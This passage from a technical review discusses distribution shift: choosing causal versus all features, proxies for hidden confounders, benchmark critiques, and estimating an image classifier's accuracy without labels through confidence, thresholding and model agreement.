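| Noise of variance 4 added to *C₁* | 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Mean of *C₁* rises by 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
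| Mean of *X* rises by 2, *C₁* unchanged | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Adding noise to *X* makes the two-variable model worse than the causal one. A location shift that raises the mean of *C₁* gives the causal model a bias of 2. The two-variable model has a bias of 1 because *X* reflects half of the rise.

Zuo and Wang derive an exact rule for three of these shifts: a change in the mean of *C₁*, noise on *C₂* and noise on *X*. The causal model has the lower error when

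$$s_X^2 - s_{C_2}^2 > \frac{2 + (2-\beta)(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{\beta}$$

where the left side is the variance of *X* minus the variance of *C₂* in the new environment, *β* is the weight on *X* in the two-variable model, and *μ* − *μ₀* is the distance that the mean of *C₁* has moved since training. Here *β* is one half, so if the mean has not moved, the threshold is 4. The difference in variances is normally 2, so it pays to drop *X* once the extra noise on it has a variance above 2. If the mean of *C₁* has also moved by 2, the threshold rises to 16 and the extra noise would need a variance above 14, because the causal model is now so inaccurate that even a very noisy *X* improves on it.

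Noise on *C₂* raises both variances equally, and a change in the mean of *C₁* only raises the threshold. So of these three shifts, only noise on *X* can make *X* harmful.

Invariant causal prediction fails in this model if the mean of *C₁* differs between training environments. Every relation between *Y* and the observed variables then differs too, so no subset of those variables passes the invariance test. Predicting the overall average of *Y* instead gives a higher error than the causal model in every environment.

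### Shifts that inputs cannot tell apart

Keeping *X* in the model gives a lower error than dropping it when the noise is on *C₁* (2.5 against 6), but a higher error when the noise is on *X* (2.5 against 2). If all the variables are normally distributed, *C₂* and *X* have the same joint distribution in both cases, and Zuo and Wang conclude that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both. The same applies to a rise in the mean of *C₁* and an equal rise in the mean of *X*.

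They draw this conclusion only about choosing variables, but it also applies to alarms, as the arithmetic in the table shows. Suppose an operator uses the causal model and monitors *C₂* and *X*. Any alarm based on those inputs is equally likely to go off whether the noise is on *C₁* or on *X*. But the model's error triples from 2 to 6 with noise on *C₁* and stays at 2 with noise on *X*, so the alarm can't distinguish a failure from a harmless shift.

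For the lender, *X* might be how late borrowers pay their phone bills. Payments could become more erratic because some households have used up their savings, which would also cause unexpected defaults, or because a phone company has installed a faulty billing system, which has nothing to do with defaults. If faulty billing systems are three times as common as savings crises and cause disturbances of the same sizes, only one alarm in four will point to a real rise in defaults. A better detector can't improve that figure, because the inputs look the same in both cases.

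In this problem, the inputs change, but the change has two possible explanations. This differs from Solozobov's loan experiment, where the monitors missed a fault that left the inputs unchanged.

An operator who uses the two-variable model is slightly better off, since the model's error rises to 2.5 in both cases and the alarm is therefore correct in both. This is partly luck, because noise of variance *w* adds (1 − *β*)²*w* to the error if it affects *C₁* and *β*²*w* if it affects *X*, and the two amounts are equal only because *β* is one half. Even then, the operator can't tell from the alarm whether to drop *X*.

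Zuo and Wang note that resolving the ambiguity requires information from outside the inputs, such as knowledge of which shifts are likely. The lender could ask the phone company whether its billing has changed, or obtain a few labels. In this model, twenty labelled cases would be enough to distinguish an error of 2 from an error of 6 about 95% of the time.

### Choosing variables from unlabelled data

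When different shifts do leave different traces in the inputs, a forecaster can use the traces to decide which variables to trust. Zuo and Wang propose a method with five steps:

1. Fit one regression for each subset of the observed variables, using the labelled data from all the training environments together. With *C₂* and *X* there are four subsets, including the empty one.
2. Summarise the inputs of each training environment, for example by the standard deviations of *C₂* and *X* and the correlation between them. This step needs no labels.
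3. Use the labels to calculate the error of every regression in every training environment.
4. Fit a rule that chooses a regression on the basis of the summary, such that the average error of the chosen regressions is as low as possible. In the simulations, this rule was a decision tree with at most two levels.
5. In a new environment, collect a batch of unlabelled inputs, calculate their summary and predict with the regression that the rule selects. One variant uses a weighted average of the regressions instead.

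The training environments must include some in which a shift has disrupted *X*. If *X* was useful in all of them, the rule with the lowest average error in step 4 is to keep *X* regardless of the summary, and the forecaster will go on using *X* after it becomes harmful.

The simulations support this. Zuo and Wang tested the method in 60 environments with mean shifts in *C₁*, noise on *C₂* or noise on *X*, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. When the training environments included the same range of shifts, the method's error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both variables and 3.38 for always using *C₂* alone. The method did just as well when the training shifts were at most half as strong as the later ones. When the training environments had no shifts, the method and always using both variables each had an error of 2.42.

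Learning the rule can take a lot of data. With very noisy outcomes and only five training environments for each type of shift, the method did worse than always keeping *X* (2.80 against 2.49). The method's theoretical guarantee also assumes that new environments come from the same population as the training ones.

A more flexible alternative, which Zuo and Wang call a *contextual predictor*, lets every coefficient vary with the summary, so the weight on *X* can fall gradually as *X* becomes noisier. It did better in the main simulation, with an error of 1.81, but it has to learn how each coefficient varies and extrapolate when a shift is stronger than any in the training data. With eight irrelevant variables added, its error was 3.02, against 2.15 for the choice among fixed regressions. When the training environments had no shifts, the errors were 3.45 and 2.42, respectively.

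### Bike rentals in Washington

For a test on real data, Zuo and Wang used 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They largely followed the set-up of *Anchor regression* (2018), in which the task is to predict rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. Each day is an environment. They divided 730 days into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four. The outcome was the square root of the number of rentals, adjusted for weekdays and holidays.

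| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
| Zuo and Wang's choice among regressions | 33.78 |
| Least squares on all four variables | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Choosing among regressions gave about 4% less error than least squares, and the contextual predictor gave about 13% less. With four variables and hundreds of training days from both years, the contextual predictor had few coefficients to learn and little need to extrapolate. Anchor regression penalises errors that differ systematically between environments, but in this test the tuning procedure set the penalty to zero, so it performed almost identically to least squares.

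Invariant causal prediction found no subset of the weather variables with a stable relation to rentals, so it predicted a constant, even though the weather could explain about a quarter of the squared error. Rain and cold almost certainly keep cyclists at home, but a test that requires the same relation on every day will reject even a real cause if other causes vary.

Whether missing causes explain the gains is less clear. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) assumes that unobserved factors related to time affect both weather and rentals in the same data, which would fit the explanation. But *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that every method tested was unstable, and concluded that the mechanism behind rentals probably varies. Zuo and Wang's theory assumes that this mechanism stays fixed, so part of the gain may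 come from adapting to a concept shift.

The test was also easier than real forecasting. For most blocks, the training data included later days as well as earlier ones. Each day's summary covered all its hours, so a forecast for the morning would have required the afternoon's weather.

### Incomes across the United States

Zuo and Wang also predicted the logarithm of people's incomes from about 1.66 million census records from 2018. The 51 environments were the US states and Puerto Rico, and the inputs, such as age, occupation and education, filled 590 columns. That was too many columns to try every subset, so they used a version of their method that gives each column a weight between 0 and 1 in each state, and trained a neural network to produce the summary.

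The method's mean squared error was 0.6140, only 0.4% lower than the 0.6165 for least squares. The contextual predictor's error was 0.6134, and anchor regression's was 0.6153. These differences are small compared with the variation between groups of states.

The choice of summary mattered much more for the contextual predictor. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary with a fixed list of averages, standard deviations and category shares, the predictor's error nearly doubled to 1.1792. Most of the increase came from Alaska, where its error was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for least squares. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states, so the predictor had to extrapolate all its coefficients. Even without Alaska, its average error would have been about 0.72, still well above that of least squares.

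With the same fixed summary, the weighting method had an error of 0.89 in Alaska and 0.6152 overall. It did somewhat worse than least squares in Alaska, but its error was limited because its weights can only shrink the coefficients of one shared model. Operators who estimate a model's error from summaries of its inputs take a similar risk, because they also have to extrapolate when an environment is unlike any in their records. They could at least check whether a new summary falls outside the range of the old ones before relying on the estimate.

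### Using proxies in a single fixed model

Other researchers have used proxies to build one model for all environments. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) train a model to withstand shifts up to a chosen strength. They start from anchor regression, which minimises the usual squared error plus *λ* times the part of that error that depends on a variable *A*, such as patients' socioeconomic status in a medical model. If *A* has mean zero and variance 1, the resulting model has the lowest worst-case error over all shifts in which the mean square of *A* is at most 1 + *λ*.

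If *A* is unobserved and the training data contain only a noisy proxy for it, the limit falls to 1 + *λρ*, where *ρ* is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from *A*. With *λ* = 4 and a proxy whose variance is half noise, the limit is 3 instead of 5. The forecaster generally can't work out *ρ* from the data, and so doesn't know how much protection the model has. Oberst and colleagues prove that two proxies with independent noise restore the full guarantee, because only *A* makes the two vary together.

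A second proxy could also help identify the cause of the ambiguous alarm, although Oberst and colleagues don't discuss monitoring. If the lender also tracked late rent payments, a savings crisis would make both phone and rent payments more erratic, while a faulty billing system would affect only the phone payments.

In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) consider a harder problem, in which the forecaster observes only proxies for the outcome's direct causes and effects. A proxy for a hidden cause tends to make predictions more stable across environments. A proxy for a hidden effect can make them less stable if the environment also influences that effect. Some proxies carry information about both causes and effects. To extract the stable part, the researchers train a model to predict a known stable variable from these mixed proxies, then use its predictions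 as an input in place of the proxies.

Mazaheri and colleagues tested this on census data from nine US states by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained the models on 2019 data and used them to make predictions for 2021, during the pandemic. Education was the stable variable. The other two were commuting time, which working from home had disrupted, and enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, whose rules had changed. They chose these few variables to make the effect easier to see.

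Average accuracy was 69.8% with the extracted information, 69.2% with education alone and 68.8% with all three variables used directly. The extracted information did better than direct use in five states, by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points, and worse in the other four, by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

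## Causal features against all features in sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared whole sets of features in sixteen prediction tasks, whereas Mazaheri and colleagues compared a handful of variables in nine states. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for their main results and found no task in which a model limited to causal features predicted better in a new environment than a model with every available feature. All the tasks involve predicting outcomes such as illness or income, rather than a model's failures.

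### The tasks and their features

In each task, a model answers a yes-or-no question from a table of data. Eight tasks concern health: diabetes, high blood pressure, sepsis, lead in children's blood, use of health care, and hospital patients' deaths, readmissions and length of stay in intensive care. Five concern money and work: income, poverty, unemployment, food stamps and public health insurance. The other three concern voting, college completion rates and whether a student correctly answers a question in ASSISTments, an online learning tool.

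In every task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on some environments and tested them on others. For example, they trained the voting models on data from outside the American South and tested them on data from the South. They trained the sepsis models on patients who had spent up to 47 hours in intensive care and tested them on patients who had been there longer.

The researchers sorted the features by hand, drawing on published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. This strict rule can leave out real causes, so they also defined a wider set of *arguably causal* features. This set contains the causal features, features that influence the outcome but may also respond to it, and features with a plausible but uncertain influence. They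 counted a feature as anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly influences it and it is hard to argue that the feature influences the outcome. Five tasks had anti-causal features.

| Task | Training environments | New environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
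| Unemployment | People with a high-school diploma | People without one | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | The rest of the United States | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Death in hospital | Intensive-care patients not on Medicare | Intensive-care patients on Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 0 |

The diabetes task uses about 1.4 million responses to a US health survey. The four causal features are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The arguably causal set adds thirteen more, including body weight, diet, exercise, drinking and income, some of which diabetes can also affect. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can lead to weight gain, and people often change their diet after a diagnosis.

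The six anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, a recent cholesterol test and health insurance. Diabetes raises the risk of the first four, and the cost of treating it encourages people to get insurance. The two remaining features, the state and the year of the survey, belong to none of these groups.

The risk of type 2 diabetes rises with age, but age is not among the 25 features, so the causal model lacks an obvious cause. High blood pressure and high cholesterol also become more common with age, so they may help predict diabetes partly by indicating age.

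### Training, tuning and two measures of success

Nastl and Hardt applied up to 23 learning methods to each set of features. The methods included ensembles of decision trees, neural networks, methods designed to withstand shifts and methods based on causal theory. They tried 50 settings of each method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the training environments. An operator without labels from the new environment would have to tune a model in the same way.

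The comparison between methods was less realistic. Nastl and Hardt kept every model that no other model beat in both the old and the new environments, then reported the best accuracy in the new one. An operator could not have known in advance which method would achieve it, so the accuracies are somewhat optimistic. But they applied the same procedure to every set of features, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them.

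The study used two measures, accuracy in the new environment and the drop in accuracy from the old environment. The drop can be misleading on its own. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people in the old environment and 12% in the new one. A model that always predicts "no" falls from 90% to 88% accuracy, a drop of 2 percentage points. A model that falls from 95% to 91% drops twice as much but is still more accurate in the new environment.

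### What the models achieved

In all sixteen tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the old and the new environments. Models using the arguably causal features also did at least as well as those using the strictly causal ones in every task, again within error bars.

Nastl and Hardt present the accuracies in charts. The next table gives the approximate range of each chart, which covers every set of features and the result of always predicting the more common answer.

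| Task | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |
| Income | 68–84% | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | 90–96% | 87–89% |

The choice of features could therefore change accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points for income in New England, but by only about one point for diabetes. Even the best diabetes models were weak. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy among people with diabetes and among people without it) was at most about 56% in the new environment, compared with 50% for always answering "no". They must have missed most of the people with diabetes.

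In seven of the sixteen tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the more common answer. Such a model's accuracy drops only because the other answer is more common in the new environment than in the original one, by 4.7 percentage points for diabetes. The drop therefore doesn't show whether causal relations are stable. This weakens the finding that the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. The drop was smaller with causal features in only one task, death in hospital, and that was because the model predicted the more common answer.

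In all five tasks with anti-causal features, those features alone did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding them to the causal features raised accuracy in the new environment in all five.

When an outcome is rare, accuracy on yes-or-no predictions can make a useful feature look worthless. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and two unrelated signs each multiply the odds by four. One sign raises the chance of disease to 31%, which is still below one half, so a model with only that sign predicts "no" for everyone. Both signs together raise the chance to 64%, so a model with both predicts "yes" for people who have both signs.

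The unemployment task is a less impressive example. One of its three anti-causal features is whether the person worked last week, and someone who did is not unemployed by the usual definition. This feature is almost part of the label, so it will remain useful in nearly any environment.

### Methods that look for stable relations

Eight tasks had enough training environments to test five methods based on causal theory. One of these, *invariant risk minimization*, looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Another, *risk extrapolation*, penalises differences in error between training environments. None of the five did better in any of the eight tasks than standard methods using the arguably causal features. The five methods' accuracy was usually between that of standard methods using the causal features and that of standard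 methods using the arguably causal features.

Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks. In four of them, no subset of features had a stable relation to the outcome, as in Zuo and Wang's test on bike rentals. In the voting task, the method identified no causes. In the unemployment task, it selected two features, a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person worked last week. Nastl and Hardt count the relationship as neither a cause nor an effect of unemployment, and having worked last week as an effect.

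Because they might have misclassified some features, the researchers repeated the comparison after removing causal features one at a time and after adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also tested 500 random subsets of features in each of fourteen tasks. A smaller set clearly beat the full set only in ASSISTments, where every better subset left out the feature recording which skill the question tested, such as rounding numbers. Including that feature may have hurt predictions because the mix of skills differed sharply between the training schools and the new ones. The feature is nevertheless causal, since the skill tested clearly influences whether a student answers correctly.

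Accuracy in the new environment fell significantly when Nastl and Hardt removed certain non-causal features, namely the hospital from the sepsis task and the state from the blood-pressure task. They suggest that hospitals serve groups with different risks, and that the state contains information about social and economic conditions. Both explanations fit the idea that non-causal features stand in for missing causes, but they proposed them after seeing the results.

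### How strong a shift has to be

Nastl and Hardt also generated artificial data so that they could control the shift. The data contained causes and effects of an outcome, other features correlated with it, and confounders, which are variables that influence two others. They drew 1,000 cases to train each model and 1,000 to test it. Before drawing the test cases, they shifted one type of variable by between 0 and 10 standard deviations of the noise.

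Using all the features gave the best accuracy in the new environment, except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features. In that case, causal features did best.

The threshold depends on how useful the effect was to begin with. In the earlier example of an outcome with one cause and one effect, the causal model's mean squared error was 1 and that of a regression on both variables was 0.5. If the mean of the effect then moves by *d*, the regression's error becomes

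$$0.5 + \frac{d^2}{4}$$

and the causal model is better only if *d* is greater than about 1.4. A smaller shift makes the regression worse than it was, but not worse than the causal model.

These artificial shifts moved variables up or down but did not reverse the relation between an outcome and a variable it affects. Such a reversal would do far more damage to a model that relies on that variable.

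### Small causal sets and a limited range of shifts

The worst-case argument for causal predictors assumes that the forecaster observes every cause, which is far from true in these tasks. In the two intensive-care tasks, the causal set contains only five of the 7,491 features. For death in hospital, these are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, which can't be expected to predict death well because they don't include how ill the patient is. In such tasks, the comparison mainly shows that more information gives better predictions.

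The arguably causal set allows a fairer comparison with the full set, but in some tasks the two are almost the same. It contains 39 of the 40 features for sepsis and 42 of the 46 for readmission, so the two sets could hardly have produced very different results. Tasks where the sets differ more, such as voting (36 of 54) and college completion (34 of 118), are more informative.

Nastl and Hardt accept that their results do not contradict the theory, but they argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They also argue that anyone who recommends causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. This is a reasonable position for a forecaster who has to work with whatever features were recorded. They add that causal effects often vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved students' results much more in Tennessee than in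 California.

The number of models also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The sixteen tasks contain only sixteen divisions into old and new environments, and training more models does not add any. The data come from eleven sources, and the two intensive-care tasks use the same 23,944 records. If harmful reversals happen in one in twenty deployments, a sample of sixteen has a 44% chance of containing none, even if the tasks are independent.

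### Whether the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter

The dispute about such datasets began with images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven datasets to test methods designed for new environments. It found that standard training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, did as well as any of these methods when implemented carefully.

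Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the datasets produce results of this kind. They focus on *spurious correlations*, which a model can exploit in the training data but don't hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and so classifies any animal on grass as a cow. A test set can reveal this mistake only if it includes enough camels on grass or cows on sand.

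*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by Salaudeen et al., states the criterion that a dataset is a reliable test if, in the new environment, the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. In the artificial example above, "sufficiently weak" means that the effect responds to the outcome with less than about 38% of its old strength, because the causal model is then the better one. At half its old strength, the effect is still worth including.

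In many benchmarks, the models that are more accurate in the old environment are also more accurate in the new one, so they lie close to a rising line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. If a spurious correlation reversed, models that relied on it heavily would do well in the old environment and badly in the new one, and the pattern would disappear. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that this happens when their conditions hold. They audited leading datasets and found that most still show the pattern, so by their criterion most cannot test whether a model withstands spurious correlations. Nastl and Hardt's results resemble this pattern, since the features that gave the best accuracy in the old environment also gave the best in the new one.

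Results can look very different when someone deliberately reverses a correlation. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2026 demonstration with synthetic data in which shape determines the label and colour only tends to agree with it. Colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. A model with standard training scored about 14% in the test, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%.

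Training data that include a reversal can prevent much of this damage. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes tests on coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label was reversed in some environments. Adding another environment with the reversed relation made the gap between the worst environment and the typical one much smaller. Zuo and Wang's method has a similar requirement.

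More recent theory also suggests that the type of dataset matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) concludes that methods for removing spurious correlations have an advantage when the misleading signal is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does in the digit tests, but can lose it when the shifts are subtle and involve many variables at once. More data helped standard training in the paper's coloured-digit experiment. With 500 training images, standard training was 13 percentage points less accurate in the new environment than a model that saw only grey images, but with 2,000 it was 3 points less accurate.

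A reversal can also occur in practice. Nastl and Hardt themselves mention a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at low risk of death and could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A model trained on hospital records would therefore classify asthma patients as low-risk. If doctors used its predictions to send them home, the relation between asthma and the risk of death could reverse.

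Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for datasets that span natural disruptions such as a pandemic. Mazaheri and colleagues' census test used such a dataset, and education alone did slightly better than all three variables together.

The criticism limits what Nastl and Hardt's results can prove, but does not overturn them. Datasets without reversals cannot show that using all features would be safe if a reversal occurred. The scarcity of reversals in popular benchmarks is only weak evidence that harmful ones are uncommon, because nobody chose these datasets to represent deployed models.

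Average accuracy may also hide reversals that affect only some cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for groups of similar examples in which models with higher accuracy in the old environment had lower accuracy in the new one. Some of the groups they found contained more than half of the test set. Such a search is bound to find some groups by chance, so it matters that the examples in them have something recognisable in common. Operators therefore have a reason to measure errors within groups of cases as well as overall.

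Label errors can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can make accuracy in the old and new environments negatively related. They also state in an earlier version of the paper that larger datasets do not solve the problem and may make it worse.

### Hidden confounding as an explanation

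In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results. They attribute the success of standard training with all features to *hidden confounding*, in which an unobserved variable influences both the inputs and the outcome. When the distribution of that variable changes, any relation among the recorded variables may change too, as in the example of the lender without data on savings.

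An invented lending example shows how this can make a model misleading. In a cheap town, 10% of borrowers who earn $30,000 default, compared with 6% of those who earn $40,000. In an expensive town, the figures are 14% at $50,000 and 10% at $60,000. Higher earners default less often in both towns. But the lender has no data on living costs, so it fits one straight line to all four points, and the predicted default rate rises by 0.8 percentage points for each extra $10,000 of income.

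Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation with the same structure. A regression on one input learned a relation with the wrong sign, and so did several methods designed for new environments, including invariant risk minimization. Adding summaries of the input in each environment, such as its average and standard deviation, recovered the correct sign. In the lending example, each town's average income would be such a summary because it indicates living costs. Adding a variable with information about the hidden confounder improved the predictions further.

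They also prove that predicting well under such shifts requires both stable relations and relations specific to each environment. They report that, in their experiments on real data, hidden confounding was common in tabular benchmarks and adding informative non-causal variables improved predictions in new environments. The importance of hospital and state in Nastl and Hardt's tasks is consistent with this explanation, but the explanation is hard to confirm for any one task because the supposed confounder is by definition missing from the data.

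Hidden confounding and a lack of reversals could both contribute to the results. Extra features that carry information about missing causes may keep helping a lender's model when those causes change, but if they help only because nothing has yet disrupted their correlation with the outcome, the model's accuracy could fall sharply the first time something does. A test on past periods can distinguish these explanations only if some of those periods include a disruption.

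### From features to failure signals

These results favour starting with a wide set of proxy signals and not discarding one merely because it doesn't cause errors. Complaints and staff overrides, for example, are effects of a model's errors, as high blood pressure can be an effect of diabetes. Anti-causal features sometimes did extremely badly in a new environment when used alone, which suggests combining such signals with others. The results also suggest not judging a signal solely by whether it triggers correct alarms on its own, because failures are rare and a weak signal may be useful only alongside another.

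Nastl and Hardt did not test any of this on failures, and the difference in the amount of data matters. Their smallest task, voting, had 8,280 labelled cases, far more than the failures a lender is likely to have on record. With so few failures, some of a hundred candidate signals will match them by chance, as some search queries matched the early flu figures.

The lender could run a similar experiment on its own records. It would train one predictor of the loss on each past loan using a few carefully chosen signals and another using all the signals, then compare the two on a region or year held out from training. Thousands of individual losses would be enough to fit the predictors, but each held-out region or year would be only one test of whether they still predict well after a shift.

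## Estimating an image classifier's accuracy from confidence and agreement

A classifier's own outputs are the easiest signals of its errors to obtain, because they are available for every new case as soon as the model has processed it. Researchers have tested these signals mostly on image classifiers, where they can blur or darken labelled photographs, estimate the model's accuracy without using the labels, and then check the estimate against the labels. Most of this work predicts failure by estimating the model's error rate, which an operator can compare with the highest rate they will accept.

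### Average confidence

For each image, a classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the highest is its *confidence*. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 0.8. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so you can estimate its accuracy without labels.

Models often lose their calibration after a shift. Suppose a road-scene classifier was trained only on summer photographs and now receives 1,000 winter ones. The road is clear in 700 of them, and the model is right on 95% of these. The other 300 show snow, which the model mistakes for a white lorry two times out of three. Its average confidence is 0.95 on both groups, so the estimated accuracy is 95%, but the model is right on only 665 + 100 = 765 photographs, or 76.5%.

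Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* why average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy. It in effect compares the model's probabilities with the model's own answers. If the model gives "lorry" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph, that photograph adds 0.05 to the estimated error, and any other label would add more. Average confidence can still underestimate accuracy if the model is usually right but gives its answers low probabilities.

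*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine existing methods on 18 image test sets, using several models and stages of training. Estimates based on average confidence differed from the true error rate by 12.3 percentage points on average, but by only 2 points on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A simple correction, which subtracts the drop in the model's average confidence from its known accuracy on the old data, did no better and was off by 12.7 points on average.

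### Setting a threshold on labelled images

In *Leveraging unlabeled data to predict out-of-distribution performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues replaced the average with a count. Their method, *average thresholded confidence*, has four steps:

1. Calculate the model's error rate on labelled source images that were not part of its training data.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the share of those images equals the error rate.
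3. Run the model on the new images and calculate the share above the threshold.
4. Take that share as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled source images wrong. The operator sorts the images by confidence and sets the threshold just above the hundredth-lowest score, say at 0.72. In the new batch, 270 of 1,000 images fall below 0.72, so the estimated accuracy is 73%. The number of source images below the threshold has to match the number of errors, but they need not be the same images, because confidence doesn't perfectly predict which answers are correct.

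Because the method counts images above a threshold, a common kind of overconfidence doesn't affect it. If a model reports 0.99 where it should report 0.9, and 0.8 where it should report 0.6, its average confidence is too high. But the ranking of the images stays the same and the threshold rises with the scores, so the estimate doesn't change.

The method does not correct for overconfidence introduced by the shift. In the winter example, the 300 snowy photographs have a confidence of 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.72, so the method counts them all as correct. In the comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues, the method's estimates of the error rate were off by 8.5 points on average, about a third less than estimates based on average confidence. On MNIST, however, they were off by 10.3 points, much worse than those based on average confidence.

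### Agreement between independently trained models

Another approach is to train a second model on the same data, with a different random start, and count how often the two disagree on new images. Some researchers use the rate of disagreement directly as an estimate of the error rate. (Disagreement can also trigger an alarm, which is how hospital researchers have used it.)

The rate at which two models disagree can match their error rate before a shift but underestimate it afterwards. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of images, and on half of those both give the same wrong answer. Each is then wrong alone on 10% of images, so they disagree on 20%, which equals the error rate. If a shift raises each model's error rate to 30%, but both make the same mistake on 20% of images, they still disagree on only 20%, and the operator sees no change. Zang and colleagues warn that such shared errors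 are likely after a shift, because the two models have the same design and training data.

In the comparison on 18 test sets, disagreement's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 14.9 points, the most of any method. They were off by about 30 points on both test sets for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On one test set for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, disagreement was off by 7 points, compared with 12 for thresholding.

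Baek, Jiang and colleagues used agreement differently in *Agreement-on-the-line* (2022). Where models show accuracy on the line, they found, the rates at which pairs of models agree on old and new images lie close to the same line. An operator can draw the agreement line without labels and then place a model's known accuracy on it. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of old images and 75% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 60%. The line through these points drops 1.5 points on new images for every point on old ones, so a model with 86% accuracy on old images should have about 69% on new ones. (The published method rescales the percentages first.)

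The method doesn't work when the accuracies don't follow a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues described the linear pattern in *Accuracy on the line* (2021) and found it weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides used for tumour detection.

Thresholding also performs poorly on the same kinds of data. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether label-free scores rank models correctly by accuracy. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the thresholding estimate had a rank correlation of 0.99 with true accuracy. The ranking was close to useless on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, where the correlation was 0.22, and on Camelyon17 slides from a new source, where it was 0.11.

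### Why every estimate needs an assumption

No method can avoid such failures in every case, because the same unlabelled data are compatible with very different accuracies. Even if the model, the labelled source images and the distribution of new images are all fixed, the true labels of the new images could match all of the model's predictions, making its accuracy 100%, or none of them, making its accuracy zero.

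An estimator's only inputs are the model, the source data and the unlabelled new images. These are the same in both worlds, so it must return the same estimate, *â*, in both. Its error is 1 − *â* in world A and *â* in world B. The two errors add up to 1, so the estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the worlds. By the same argument, if the model's accuracy is 90% in one world and 60% in the other, any estimate is off by at least 15 points in one of them.

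An assumption about the shift, such as covariate shift, helps by ruling out one of the worlds. If *q(x)* is the distribution of new images, the model's error rate under covariate shift is

$$R_T(f) = \int q(x) \sum_{y \neq f(x)} p(y \mid x)\,dx$$

The operator can estimate *q* from the new images and *p(y | x)* from the old labels. But this works only for new images that have counterparts among the old ones. If no old image shows snow, the labels of snowy images could be anything, so worlds A and B both remain possible for them.

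Average confidence and thresholding also require the relation between confidence and correctness to stay the same. Both methods fail in the winter example even though it is a pure covariate shift, since a photograph of a snowy road shows a road whatever the season.

An operator can sometimes make a weaker assumption. If experts are sure that the relation between image and label has changed for at most 5% of the new images, the true accuracy is within 5 percentage points of what it would be if the relation had not changed.

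### Reweighting old cases to resemble the new ones

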